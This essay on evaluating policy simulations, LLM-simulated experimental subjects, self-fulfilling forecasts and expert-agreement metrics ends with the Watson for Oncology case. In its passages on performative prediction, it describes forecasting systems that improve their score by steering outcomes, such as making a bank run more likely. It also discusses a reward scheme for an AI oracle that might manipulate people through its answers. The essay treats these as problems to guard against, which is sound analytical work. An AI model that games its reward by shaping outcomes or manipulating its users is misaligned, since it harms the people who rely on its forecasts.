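A model can estimate what halving the payroll tax would have done even if no region has tried it. The estimate follows from the model's assumptions, so a user has to know what they are.

A *structural economic model* starts from assumptions about what people and firms want and what limits them. The analyst might assume that firms hire until another worker costs as much as that worker produces, and then calculate how many people they would hire at half the tax. An *agent-based model* gives each simulated person or firm a rule of behaviour, such as "hire when orders have exceeded capacity for three months". The analyst changes the tax, lets thousands of agents interact and adds up the results. This can produce effects that no single rule specifies, such as a chain of closures after one large firm cuts its orders, but the analyst still has to choose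 the rules.

In a *war game*, people play the decision makers. The designers fix the scenario and the available actions, and the answer comes from what the players choose. A language model can also stand in for a population. The analyst describes a person and an option, prompts the model to predict how that person would respond, and repeats this for thousands of profiles. This method assumes that patterns in the model's training text carry over to an option nobody has tried.

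*Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such simulations remove the need for the potential outcomes framework, because an analyst can observe the same simulated subject under every treatment. But the difference between the model's outputs under two options equals the effect on a real person only if the outputs change as that person's outcome would. Nobody can check this for a single person, because that person's outcome is observed under only one option (Holland's problem).

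### Why a good fit to the past is not enough

Suppose a city spent $2 million on job training and 70% of the trainees found work. One model gives the success rate as $50 + 10s$, where $s$ is spending in millions. Another gives it as $90 - 5s^2$, perhaps because a larger programme admits people with weaker prospects. Both give 70% at $s = 2$, which matches the city's record exactly. At $s = 3$, the first predicts 80% and the second 45%.

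A year of spending $1 million would show which of these models was wrong, because they predict 60% and 85% at that level. But no amount of data from years with spending of $2 million or less could distinguish the first model from a third, in which the success rate rises the same way up to $2 million and then stays at 70%.

A model can also fail because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), and economists now call it the *Lucas critique*. One of his examples is a tax credit that refunds part of the price of new machines. Suppose the credit is 10%, a machine costs $100 and loses 15% of its value each year, and finance costs 14% a year. Without a credit, a firm that buys a machine and uses it for a year spends $114, including finance, and still has a machine worth $85, so the year's use costs $29. A permanent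 credit cuts the price of new machines to $90 and the value of year-old ones to $76.50, so the yearly cost falls by $2.90, to $26.10.

Now suppose firms know that the credit lasts only one year at a time and returns after an average of five years. In a year with the credit, a firm pays $90 for a machine that will be worth $85 next year, when new ones cost $100 again. Using it for the year costs $102.60 − $85 = $17.60. In a year without the credit, the one-in-five chance that it returns next year lowers the machine's expected resale value to $83.30, which raises the cost of using it to $30.70. The credit therefore lowers the cost by $13.10, about 4.5 times the $2.90.

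In Lucas's model, the number of machines that firms want changes in proportion to this cost. A forecast that treats every tax change as permanent would therefore greatly understate the effect of a temporary credit, although Lucas expected the understatement to be somewhat smaller if firms took time to adjust. A good forecasting record wouldn't reveal the error, because forecasters at the time routinely shifted their equations when recent errors all ran in one direction. This kept short-term forecasts accurate but didn't show how firms would respond to a new policy.

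*Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* describes a way to simulate policies while letting expectations respond to them. It assumes instead that people understand the new policy and forecast its effects correctly. Lucas thought economists could assess stable, well-understood rules this way, but he saw no reason to hope for accurate forecasts of the effects of one-off tax changes. To assess the 1962 credit, an analyst would have to work out what rule firms believed the government was following.

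### How to test a simulation

An analyst can test a simulation on experiments in which people tried both options. The analyst first freezes the model, including its settings and any prompts, and records its predictions before comparing them with the results. Otherwise the analyst can keep adjusting the model until its predictions match. Freezing may be impossible with a commercial language model. Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology, points out that the developer can change or retire such a model without notice. The results of the experiments should also be absent from the model's training data.

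The analyst then has to compare effects as well as levels. Suppose a campaign raised support for a policy from 50% to 53%. One model predicts 40% without the campaign and 43% with it, while another predicts 52% and 51%. The first model gets the effect exactly right, even though the second is much closer on both levels. A city that relied on the second model would reject a campaign that works, because the model predicts a drop in support.

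An average error can hide large differences between types of cases, so the analyst should report errors separately for, say, attitudes and behaviour, or for each group the decision affects.

The last step is to vary the assumptions that determine the ranking. Suppose a simulated wind plant produces 100,000 megawatt-hours a year at a cost of $3 million, and a solar plant produces 60,000 at a cost of $1.4 million. At $50 per megawatt-hour, wind earns $2 million and solar earns $1.6 million. Solar earns more if the price is below $40. A company can more easily judge whether the price is likely to fall below $40 than judge a claim that wind earns $400,000 more.

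### Language models as experimental subjects

The best-known test of this kind used GPT-4, a 2023 model. In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate the participants' answers under each condition and used the differences between conditions as predicted effects. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters. The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation remained high for studies that became public only after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model's memorizing the results can't explain it.

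However, GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. A correlation doesn't show this, because predictions of 2, 4 and 6 points correlate perfectly with real effects of 1, 2 and 3. A city that would pay for a campaign only if it raised vaccination by 3 points might wrongly pay for one with a predicted effect of 4 and a real effect of 2. Human forecasters also overestimated the effects, according to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*. Bickley notes that combining their forecasts with GPT-4's was more accurate than using either alone. The predictions are therefore better suited to choosing which messages to test than to deciding whether any of them is worth its cost.

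GPT-4's predictions also correlated less strongly with the 606 effects in a second set of 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many interventions at once, though expert forecasters did no better. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes another test, in which GPT-4 picked the right result for about 78% of 319 published field experiments but did worse on studies about gender or those conducted outside Western countries.

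*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) reports on 156 psychology and management experiments repeated with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects but only 46–63% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Recommending different options for different people relies on such interactions.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether simulations with more realistic answers also predict treatment effects better. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 climate interventions or none. Three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) received each participant's profile and predicted that person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and performance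 on a task that earned tree planting.

The models' predictions for individuals were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, slightly worse than two ordinary regressions fitted to real answers, which were off by 23 to 24 points. But the models' predicted average effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' error of 4.3 to 4.4. Across countries, the correlation between the error for individuals and the error for average effects was only 0.10.

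Li and Ji then chose prompts by checking them only against people who had received no intervention, as an analyst would have to for an untried option. The prompt that produced the most realistic answers included real answers from six similar people, but it made the predicted effects less accurate in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of tree planting, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that took the model step by step from a person's values to their likely response made the predicted effects more accurate in 8 of the 9 combinations, but it didn't consistently score better on the realism check.

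Behaviour was the hardest outcome to predict. Belief in climate change correlated with tree planting at 0.11 among real participants, but at 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's basic simulation. The model seems to have predicted what people would do largely from what they would say. When Li and Ji rewrote three of the interventions to argue the opposite, the predicted attitudes generally moved in the expected direction, but the predicted actions followed no consistent pattern. An analyst can run this reversal check even when nobody has tried the option, although passing it wouldn't prove the predictions accurate.

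Developers have since surpassed these small models, and the experiments concerned only climate change, so the errors may differ in size for newer models or other subjects. Further training may also help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on individual responses from a data set of 2.9 million, collected in 210 past experiments. They report that the trained model's answers matched the distribution of human answers in unseen studies 36% better. That figure measures how well the model predicts levels, so it doesn't show that predicted effects improved as much.

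The same caution applies to simulations of particular people. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes an earlier project that built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The agents reproduced their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, for example, the agents would match 68%. However, Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a newer study that found such "digital twins" don't yet replicate the views of the individuals they represent.

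*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* focuses on using predictions to support a real experiment rather than replace it. For example, researchers could use a model to predict how each participant would answer without the treatment, then compare how far the actual answers in each group differ from those predictions. Random assignment balances the model's errors between the groups, so a poor simulation doesn't bias the result. The option still has to be tried on real people, but if the predictions account for half of the variation in their answers, the trial needs only about half as many participants.

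### War games with human and simulated players

Nobody can run an experiment on a military crisis, so researchers can only compare one simulation with another. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advise the American president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then planned a response after the weapon caused Chinese casualties by mistake. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated 80 games with teams of six.

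Lamparth and colleagues found no significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and only 9 for GPT-4o, the newest of the three models. This is a weak standard for agreement because there were only 48 human teams. If half of those teams chose an action, the simulated share would have to differ by roughly 18 percentage points to count as significant.

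Human and simulated teams seem more alike when we compare how details of the scenario affected their choices. All of them responded to whether China was trying to escalate, and none responded detectably to the weapon's accuracy. Only GPT-3.5's choices depended on how well the crew was trained. But describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the simulated games, so simulations with these models couldn't show how a different group of advisers would have acted.

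Even the human game can't show what would have happened if the president had kept the weapon switched off, because the designers wrote its use and the accident into the scenario regardless of what the teams recommended. The game shows how experts say they would respond to an accident, which is useful for planning, but estimating the consequences of each response requires another method.

### When the adviser supplies the simulation

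When an adviser also supplies the simulation used to check the advice, the advice can appear to be right because the simulation contains the same error. Suppose a language model overrates television campaigns. It recommends one, and when asked to simulate the public's response to television and to leaflets, it predicts that television would have done better. The same problem arises when an economist defends a recommendation with a model built on the same beliefs.

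Agreement between an adviser and a simulation is informative only if their errors are at least partly separate. Suppose each picks the better of two options 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree in 58% of cases (0.49 + 0.09), and when they agree they are right 84% of the time. If the simulation makes the same errors as the adviser, they always agree but are right only 70% of the time.

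Related models share some errors. In the war game, all three OpenAI models chose "hold fire unless fired upon" and a surge in domestic defence production more often than the experts did, though the models differed from each other in other ways. Models from different developers may share errors too. The three models that exaggerated effects in the 156 psychology and management experiments came from three different companies. So did the three in Li and Ji's study, where the prompt that produced the most realistic answers usually made effects less accurate for all of them. None of these studies had a model judge its own recommendation, so they don't show how much false support an adviser would get from shared errors.

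Simulated results could also make later models less independent. Josef Brüderl, a professor at LMU Munich quoted in taz, fears a cycle in which researchers publish results from synthetic data and those results then help to generate more synthetic data.

Della Penna's principle of keeping an adviser's report out of its own evaluation suggests that someone other than the adviser should choose and freeze the simulation before hearing the recommendation. The decision maker can then run the adviser and the simulation on past experiments and check how often the simulation repeats the adviser's mistakes. Suppose each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the simulation would repeat about 30% of the adviser's mistakes. If it repeats 80% of them, its agreement raises the chance that the adviser is right only from 70% to 73%.

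## When advice changes the outcome it is judged by

When people act on advice, the advice partly causes the outcomes used to judge it. Advice can change which option the decision maker takes, as when a warning leads physicians to treat a patient. A forecast can also change how people behave without any decision maker choosing differently, as when a newspaper predicts a run on a bank and its readers withdraw their money. Researchers call a forecast *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts.

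Suppose a model correctly predicts that each of 100 hospital patients has a 40% chance of dying under usual care. Physicians respond with a treatment that cuts the risk to 10%, and ten patients die. Comparing the deaths with the forecast would suggest that the model overstated the risk fourfold. Now suppose a model predicts that another 100 patients will all die, although 20 of them would live with full care. Physicians withdraw care in response, so those 20 die with the rest and the forecast appears perfectly accurate.

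The warning was *self-defeating* and the forecast of certain death was *self-fulfilling*. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) describe a similar pair in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. A forecast that a patient will soon return to hospital can prompt follow-up care that prevents the return, while a forecast of death can lead physicians to stop the treatment that was keeping the patient alive.

The other 80 patients in the second group would have died anyway, so the forecast changed only how they died. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls such prophecies "operative" and argues that they also prevent learning. These 80 patients look the same in the hospital's records as the 20 who could have lived.

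### Accurate models that do harm

Hospitals often judge a model by how well it separates patients who will do well from those who won't, usually measured by the *AUC*. For a model that predicts survival, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises.

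In their main example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and gives the treatment only to patients with better forecasts, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats the wrong patients.

Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. When the hospital gave everyone radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow tumours and 40 with fast ones survived. Radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours, but without it only 20 patients with fast tumours survive. Under the new policy, 20 more people die, and the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

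The useful warning has the opposite effect. Suppose the hospital also has 100 patients with a 10% risk of death. Before the warning, the model's AUC is 0.70. Once treatment has cut the high-risk group's mortality to 10%, both groups have the same mortality and the AUC falls to 0.50, which is no better than chance. If the hospital judged the model by AUC alone, it would drop a model whose warnings had led to treatment that saved 30 lives.

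A rise in AUC can be a good or bad sign, depending on what the model predicts and what the hospital did before. The table shows the results van Amsterdam and colleagues derived.

| Predicted outcome and new policy | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome, treat high-risk patients | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Bad outcome, treat high-risk patients | Treat everybody | Benefit | Harm |
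| Good outcome, treat patients likely to do well | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Good outcome, treat patients likely to do well | Treat everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The table assumes that patients differ in a single yes-or-no characteristic and that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals rarely meet these assumptions, so the table is more useful as a warning than as a diagnostic tool.

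Another common check is *calibration*. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk go on to have the event. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it has either changed no treatments or changed them only where treatment makes no difference. A model that starts out calibrated should therefore lose its calibration in use, whether it helps patients or harms them. In the radiotherapy example, the model forecasts 40% survival for patients with fast tumours, but survival falls to 20%. That drop is a reason for alarm, although another change at the same time could also explain it.

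These results come from theory and simulation, not patient data. In the simulations, some harmful models had a rising AUC even when the treatment's effect varied little between patients. It is harder to say how often this happens in practice. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report that few such models have improved patients' outcomes despite extensive research, but they illustrate the feedback with constructed cases. They suggest measuring how consistently clinicians act on a model's warnings. If clinicians nearly always act and the forecasts look too pessimistic, the model may be succeeding. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, American and European medical regulators mostly propose monitoring predictive performance, which can't distinguish success from harm.

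### Learning from a contaminated record

Retraining a model on recent outcomes can make the problem worse. In one of Balcarcel and colleagues' cases, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure. The hospital requires at least a 10% chance before it offers a machine that oxygenates the blood, so these patients don't get it, and they die. When the developers retrain the model on these deaths, its forecast falls to 0%. The machine may have improved enough to save some such patients, but the hospital has stopped collecting the data that would show this.

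Retraining can also undo a good warning. After the treatment has cut deaths from 40% to 10%, a retrained model would forecast 10%. Physicians would then stop treating these patients, deaths would return to 40%, and the next version would issue the warning again.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom physicians treated despite a poor forecast. This reduces the effect of earlier predictions on later ones, but if those patients looked unusually strong, the forecasts for other patients will be too optimistic.

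### Stable and optimal forecasts

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts would invalidate themselves by changing what people did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe how Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that a forecast can be correct even though people react to it. Let $R(p)$ be the probability of an event after someone publicly forecasts it with probability $p$. $R(0)$ can't be below 0 and $R(1)$ can't be above 1, so if $R$ has no jumps, its graph must meet the line $R(p) = p$ somewhere. At that point, called a *fixed point*, the forecast equals the probability of the event after people have reacted.

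In 2020 Juan Perdomo and three colleagues extended this idea to machine learning under the name *performative prediction*. Their *distribution map* gives the data that would result from using each model. $R$ is the equivalent for a single forecast. A model is *stable* if no other model would have a lower expected loss on the data that results from using the first. It is *optimal* if no other model would have a lower expected loss when each is evaluated on the data that results from its own use.

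These can be very different. Suppose that announcing $p$ makes an event's probability

$$R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p.$$

The fixed point is 0.4, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Now suppose the forecaster's loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. (This loss ranks forecasts in the same order as the quadratic score.) The expected loss is

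$$R(p)(1-p)^2 + \big(1-R(p)\big)p^2 = 0.2 + 0.1p.$$

| Forecast | Resulting probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Forecasting 0 gives the lowest loss, 0.20, although the event then has a 20% chance of happening. The forecast of 0.4 is stable and exactly right, but its loss is higher, at 0.24. Forecasting 0 makes the event rarer and so easier to predict, which lowers the loss by 0.08, while the error in the forecast adds only 0.04. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of improving a score *steering*, as opposed to learning. If the probability had stayed at 0.4, forecasting 0 would have raised the loss to 0.40.

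An organization can test whether its model is stable by fitting a new one to its current data and checking whether the new one does better. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains why there is no such test for optimality. Such a test would require knowing how every other model would have done on the data that model would have produced, which nobody has seen.

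Repeated retraining often leads to a stable model. A forecaster who starts at 0 in this example will see the event happen 20% of the time and forecast 0.2, then see it 30% of the time and forecast 0.3, then 0.35, and so on towards 0.4. Perdomo and his colleagues proved that retraining converges like this if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function is well-behaved. The hospital's warning doesn't meet these conditions. If physicians treat everyone with a forecast of at least 20%, mortality is 10% for those patients and 40% for everyone with a lower forecast. No forecast matches the mortality it leads to, so retraining switches between 40% and 10% forever.

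### When a score can reward a forecast that comes true

A forecast at a fixed point is honest in that it matches what the expert expects to happen once it is public. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, for every strictly proper score, there are situations with exactly one fixed point in which some other forecast has a higher expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions, a fixed point almost never has the highest expected score unless it is at an extreme such as 0 or 1.

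The error is small if the forecast has little influence. For a yes-or-no event and the quadratic score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast $p$ and the resulting probability is at most

$$s\,\big|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big|,$$

where $s$ is the most that the probability can change per unit of change in the forecast. If $s$ is 0.1 and the best-scoring forecast is 30%, the forecast is off by no more than 2 percentage points. With more influence, the errors can be substantial. In simulations with five possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

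For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can create a score that brings the best report as close to a fixed point as they want. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with this guarantee requires stakes that vary enormously with the probability. An expert might have millions of dollars at stake when the probability is near 2/3 and a few cents when it is near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

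Even an expert who always reports a fixed point may have a choice between several. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example of a bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once made. Under their formula, however, forecasting that a run is certain gets the best expected quadratic score. That forecast raises the probability of a run to 94.6% and has an expected squared loss of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecast of 10%. A newspaper that used this score to train a forecasting system would therefore reward it for making a bank run more likely.

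Training can avoid this motive to steer outcomes if the developer fits each new forecast to the outcomes that followed the previous one, as if those outcomes would stay the same. The system is then not rewarded for changing them. The forecasts will still reach a fixed point under suitable conditions, but which one they reach depends on the first forecast. In the bank example, forecasts that start just below 60% move towards 10%, and those that start just above move towards 90%. Prediction markets can also produce forecasts close to a fixed point if each trader has too little influence on the price to gain much by steering the outcome.

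### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

Calibration is possible even where no fixed point exists, if the forecaster can randomize. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that existing algorithms can find approximately calibrated forecasts however people respond to the forecasts, even when the response jumps at a threshold. The error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases.

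Suppose the model at the hospital with a 20% threshold forecasts 20% for a randomly chosen two thirds of the high-risk patients and 19.9% for the rest. Physicians treat the first group, of whom 10% die, and give the rest usual care, under which 40% die. Overall mortality is 20%, which matches the forecasts if a check treats 19.9% and 20% as the same. But the model has in effect assigned treatment at random, and twice as many patients die as would have if everyone had been treated.

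Perdomo shows that calibrated forecasts can also be as inaccurate as possible. In his example, the probability of an event is slightly closer to 50% than the forecast, so a forecast of 0 gives the event a 1% chance and a forecast of 1 gives it a 99% chance. A forecaster who randomly alternates between 50% and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but the event is then a coin toss and the expected squared loss is 0.25. Always forecasting 0, or always forecasting 1, would have a loss of only 0.01. The calibrated forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, and no other forecast would have a noticeably higher loss.

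A low loss isn't enough to make a forecast good, though. If the event is a bank run, forecasting 0 and forecasting 1 are equally accurate here but lead to very different results. Someone has to decide which outcome is better, because accuracy doesn't measure that.

### Forecasting each action and withholding some advice

If a forecast affects the outcome only through the decision, the adviser can give a separate forecast for each option. A forecast of "40% with usual care and 10% with the treatment" remains correct whatever the physicians do. Balcarcel and colleagues call this *prediction under intervention*. Such forecasts require evidence about patients who received each option, ideally from a randomized trial.

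Forecasting each option separately doesn't help when people react to the forecast itself. A lender can account for high interest rates making default more likely by predicting default at each rate. But Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that customers may also change their financial habits to get a better rating. Hudson's zero-sum scores, like separate forecasts, address the influence that forecasts have on outcomes through the choice of option.

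Withholding advice at random works for both kinds of influence. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with a forecast 40% risk of death and randomly withholds the warning for 50 of them. About 20 of the 50 die, which supports the forecast with a standard error of 7 percentage points. Only 10% of the other patients die, which suggests that the warning reduces the death rate by about 30 percentage points. The hospital can also use the 50 cases to retrain the model, because warnings did not affect their outcomes. But warnings would have prevented about 15 of the 20 deaths, so it makes more sense to withhold them in a trial at the outset, before anyone knows whether they help. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend such a trial.

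### Scoring a forecast only when nobody reads it

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a reward scheme that removes the motive to steer the outcome. They designed it for a very capable AI that only answers questions but might manipulate people through its answers. In a small, random share of cases, nobody sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and rewards the AI using a proper scoring rule. In all other cases, people read the answer and the AI gets no reward.

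If $E$ is the event that nobody reads the answer, the best report for an outcome $F$ is its expected value given $E$. The forecaster can't influence that value, because an unread answer changes nothing. This makes the method well suited to warnings. The hospital's model would forecast 40%, the mortality without a warning, and would not be penalized if the warning prevented deaths. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want this kind of self-defeating prediction.

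The drawback is that the answer describes what would happen if nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but the network's reward did not favor reporting it. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for the ones people read.

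The forecaster also learns only from unread answers, so if 1% are unread, 10,000 questions provide 100 training examples. When an answer goes unread, the decision maker has to act without the advice. They also can't ask a second forecaster the same question, because the first might then predict what happens when people read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which answers go unread only in the system's planning model. Users then always get their answer, but its quality depends on how well the model represents a world where nobody reads it.

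The method also reveals nothing about untaken options. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if somebody tries the treatment when nobody reads the answer.

### Estimating the effect of the forecast

An analyst can also try to measure the forecast's influence and allow for it. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) propose fitting a second model that predicts the outcome from a person's characteristics and the forecast that person received. The analyst can then enter a different forecast to estimate what would have happened.

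This usually fails if the original forecast depended only on the recorded characteristics. Suppose a lender's forecast of default always equals the customer's debt ratio $x$, and customers default with probability $0.1 + 0.6x$. Debt alone may explain this relationship, or the probability may be $0.1 + 0.1x$ plus half the forecast, because a higher forecast brings a higher interest rate. Both explanations fit the data equally well. But if a new model forecast 0.2 for a customer whose debt ratio is 0.6, the chance of default would be 46% under the first explanation and 26% under the second.

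Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the data can separate the two explanations:

- The forecasts contain some randomness, for instance because the lender adds noise to protect privacy. Similar customers then receive different forecasts.
- The forecasting model is more complicated than the direct relationship between characteristics and outcomes. If risk rises smoothly with debt but the forecasts go up and down, outcomes that follow those movements reveal the forecasts' effect.
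- The forecasts come in a few grades, while the direct relationship is continuous. A jump in defaults where the grade changes is then due to the grade.

Randomness is the easiest of the three situations to rely on, because an organization can create it deliberately. The other two depend on assumptions about how characteristics affect outcomes. In all three, the organization must have recorded the forecast each person received, but many data sets contain only characteristics and outcomes. The method also assumes that a forecast affects only the person it is about. This rules out a public forecast of a bank run, because every depositor reacts to the same forecast and to what the other depositors do.

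## Using agreement with experts in place of outcomes

Evaluators often judge an adviser by how often it agrees with experts. A hospital can run old cases through a new system and count how often the recommendations match its physicians' choices. This is quick and cheap, doesn't change any patient's treatment, and doesn't require knowing how the untaken option would have turned out. Researchers call the share of matches *agreement* or *concordance*, and they often use it to test computer systems that recommend cancer treatments.

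The agreement rate depends on what counts as a match. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* lists results for a system called Lung Cancer Assistant. A rule-based version exactly matched the recorded treatment 57% of the time, and a probabilistic version 27% of the time. With partial matches included, the rates were 79% and 76%.

### What an agreement rate can show

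Suppose each case has exactly one right option. The adviser and the expert agree in a share $a$ of cases, and the expert is right in a share $e$. Let $c$ be the share in which they agree and are both right. The adviser may also be right where the two disagree and the expert is wrong, which happens in a share $1 - a - e + c$ of cases. The adviser's accuracy $x$ therefore satisfies

$$c \le x \le 1 - a - e + 2c.$$

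The agreement rate doesn't determine $c$. It can be as low as $a + e - 1$ (or 0, if that is negative) and as high as the smaller of $a$ and $e$. Using the lowest value on the left and the highest on the right gives

$$\max(0,\; a + e - 1) \;\le\; x \;\le\; 1 - |a - e|.$$

If the expert is right 80% of the time, the limits are as follows.

| Agreement with the expert | Adviser's possible accuracy |
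|---|---|
| 60% | 40% to 80% |
| 80% | 60% to 100% |
| 95% | 75% to 85% |
| 100% | 80% |

An adviser that agrees with an expert in 80% of cases could be perfect, disagreeing only when the expert is wrong, or it could repeat all the expert's mistakes and add as many of its own.

The more often an adviser agrees with the expert, the closer its accuracy must be to the expert's. An adviser that agrees 95% of the time can be at most 5 percentage points more or less accurate than the expert. That may be enough for a clinic that has no specialist and mainly wants a cheap substitute for one, but it is little use to a hospital that hopes to improve on its specialists.

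A system that agrees with an expert more often than the expert is right must share some of the expert's mistakes. If they agree in 95% of cases and the expert is right in 80%, they give the same wrong answer in at least 15%.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM sold Watson for Oncology to hospitals around the world. For each patient, it sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Most of the early research on it measured agreement with oncologists, and by 2021 Zhou, Zeng and Li, in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, could combine nine such studies covering 2,463 patients. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* gives these rates from three countries:

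| Cancer | India | Thailand | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 93% | 76% | 79% |
| Lung | 96% | 91% | 97% |
| Colon | 81% | 89% (with rectal) | 89% (stage II only) |
| Rectal | 93% | 89% (with colon) | not given |

In an unpublished Danish study, the agreement rate was only about 33%, and the hospital decided not to buy the system. This figure comes from a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, which Scientific American published as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

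According to the investigation, Watson learned its recommendations from the preferences of physicians at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, rather than from their patients' outcomes. The agreement rates therefore partly measure how closely other hospitals' practice resembled that hospital's. In China, the main reason for disagreement was cost, which doesn't show whether the recommended drugs worked. If oncologists in India and New York shared a mistaken belief about a drug, the study would have counted their agreement as a success.

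STAT's reporters watched three oncologists decide what Watson should recommend for bladder cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. Little evidence supported any of the options. A physician who later agreed with the recommendation would have been agreeing with the opinion of those three oncologists, no matter how much data the system could search.

The Indian figure for breast cancer rose after specialists took a second look at some of the cases. Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018), in *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, compared Watson with a hospital's tumour board, a group of specialists who discuss difficult cases, on 638 breast cancers. IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care* reported early results from this work. Watson matched 73% of the board's original decisions, and 90% once the board had reconsidered cases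 in the light of current science. (The published figure is 93%.)

IBM took the rise in agreement as a sign that Watson had kept up with the science. But the board reconsidered only the cases in which it had disagreed with Watson, so the review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The study would have missed any cases in which the board had agreed with Watson but would have changed its decision because of newer evidence.

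The agreement rate was 45% for breast cancer that had spread and, according to HMP Global Learning Network, 80% for cancer that had not. Both figures probably come from the first comparison, since they can't average 90%. IBM wrote that "Watson wasn't wrong" in the cases where the cancer had spread, because the physicians had overridden sound advice to suit individual patients. That may be true, but an evaluator who counts high agreement in an adviser's favour and excuses low agreement can't discover that the advice is bad.

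Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) summarizes a STAT report on slides that STAT obtained in 2018 from IBM's internal presentations. In one example, Watson recommended a drug for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug's label warns against giving it to patients with serious bleeding. According to the documents, the problem was Watson's training on invented cases, for which one or two physicians had given their preferred treatments. The documents also said IBM had designed studies to produce favourable results.

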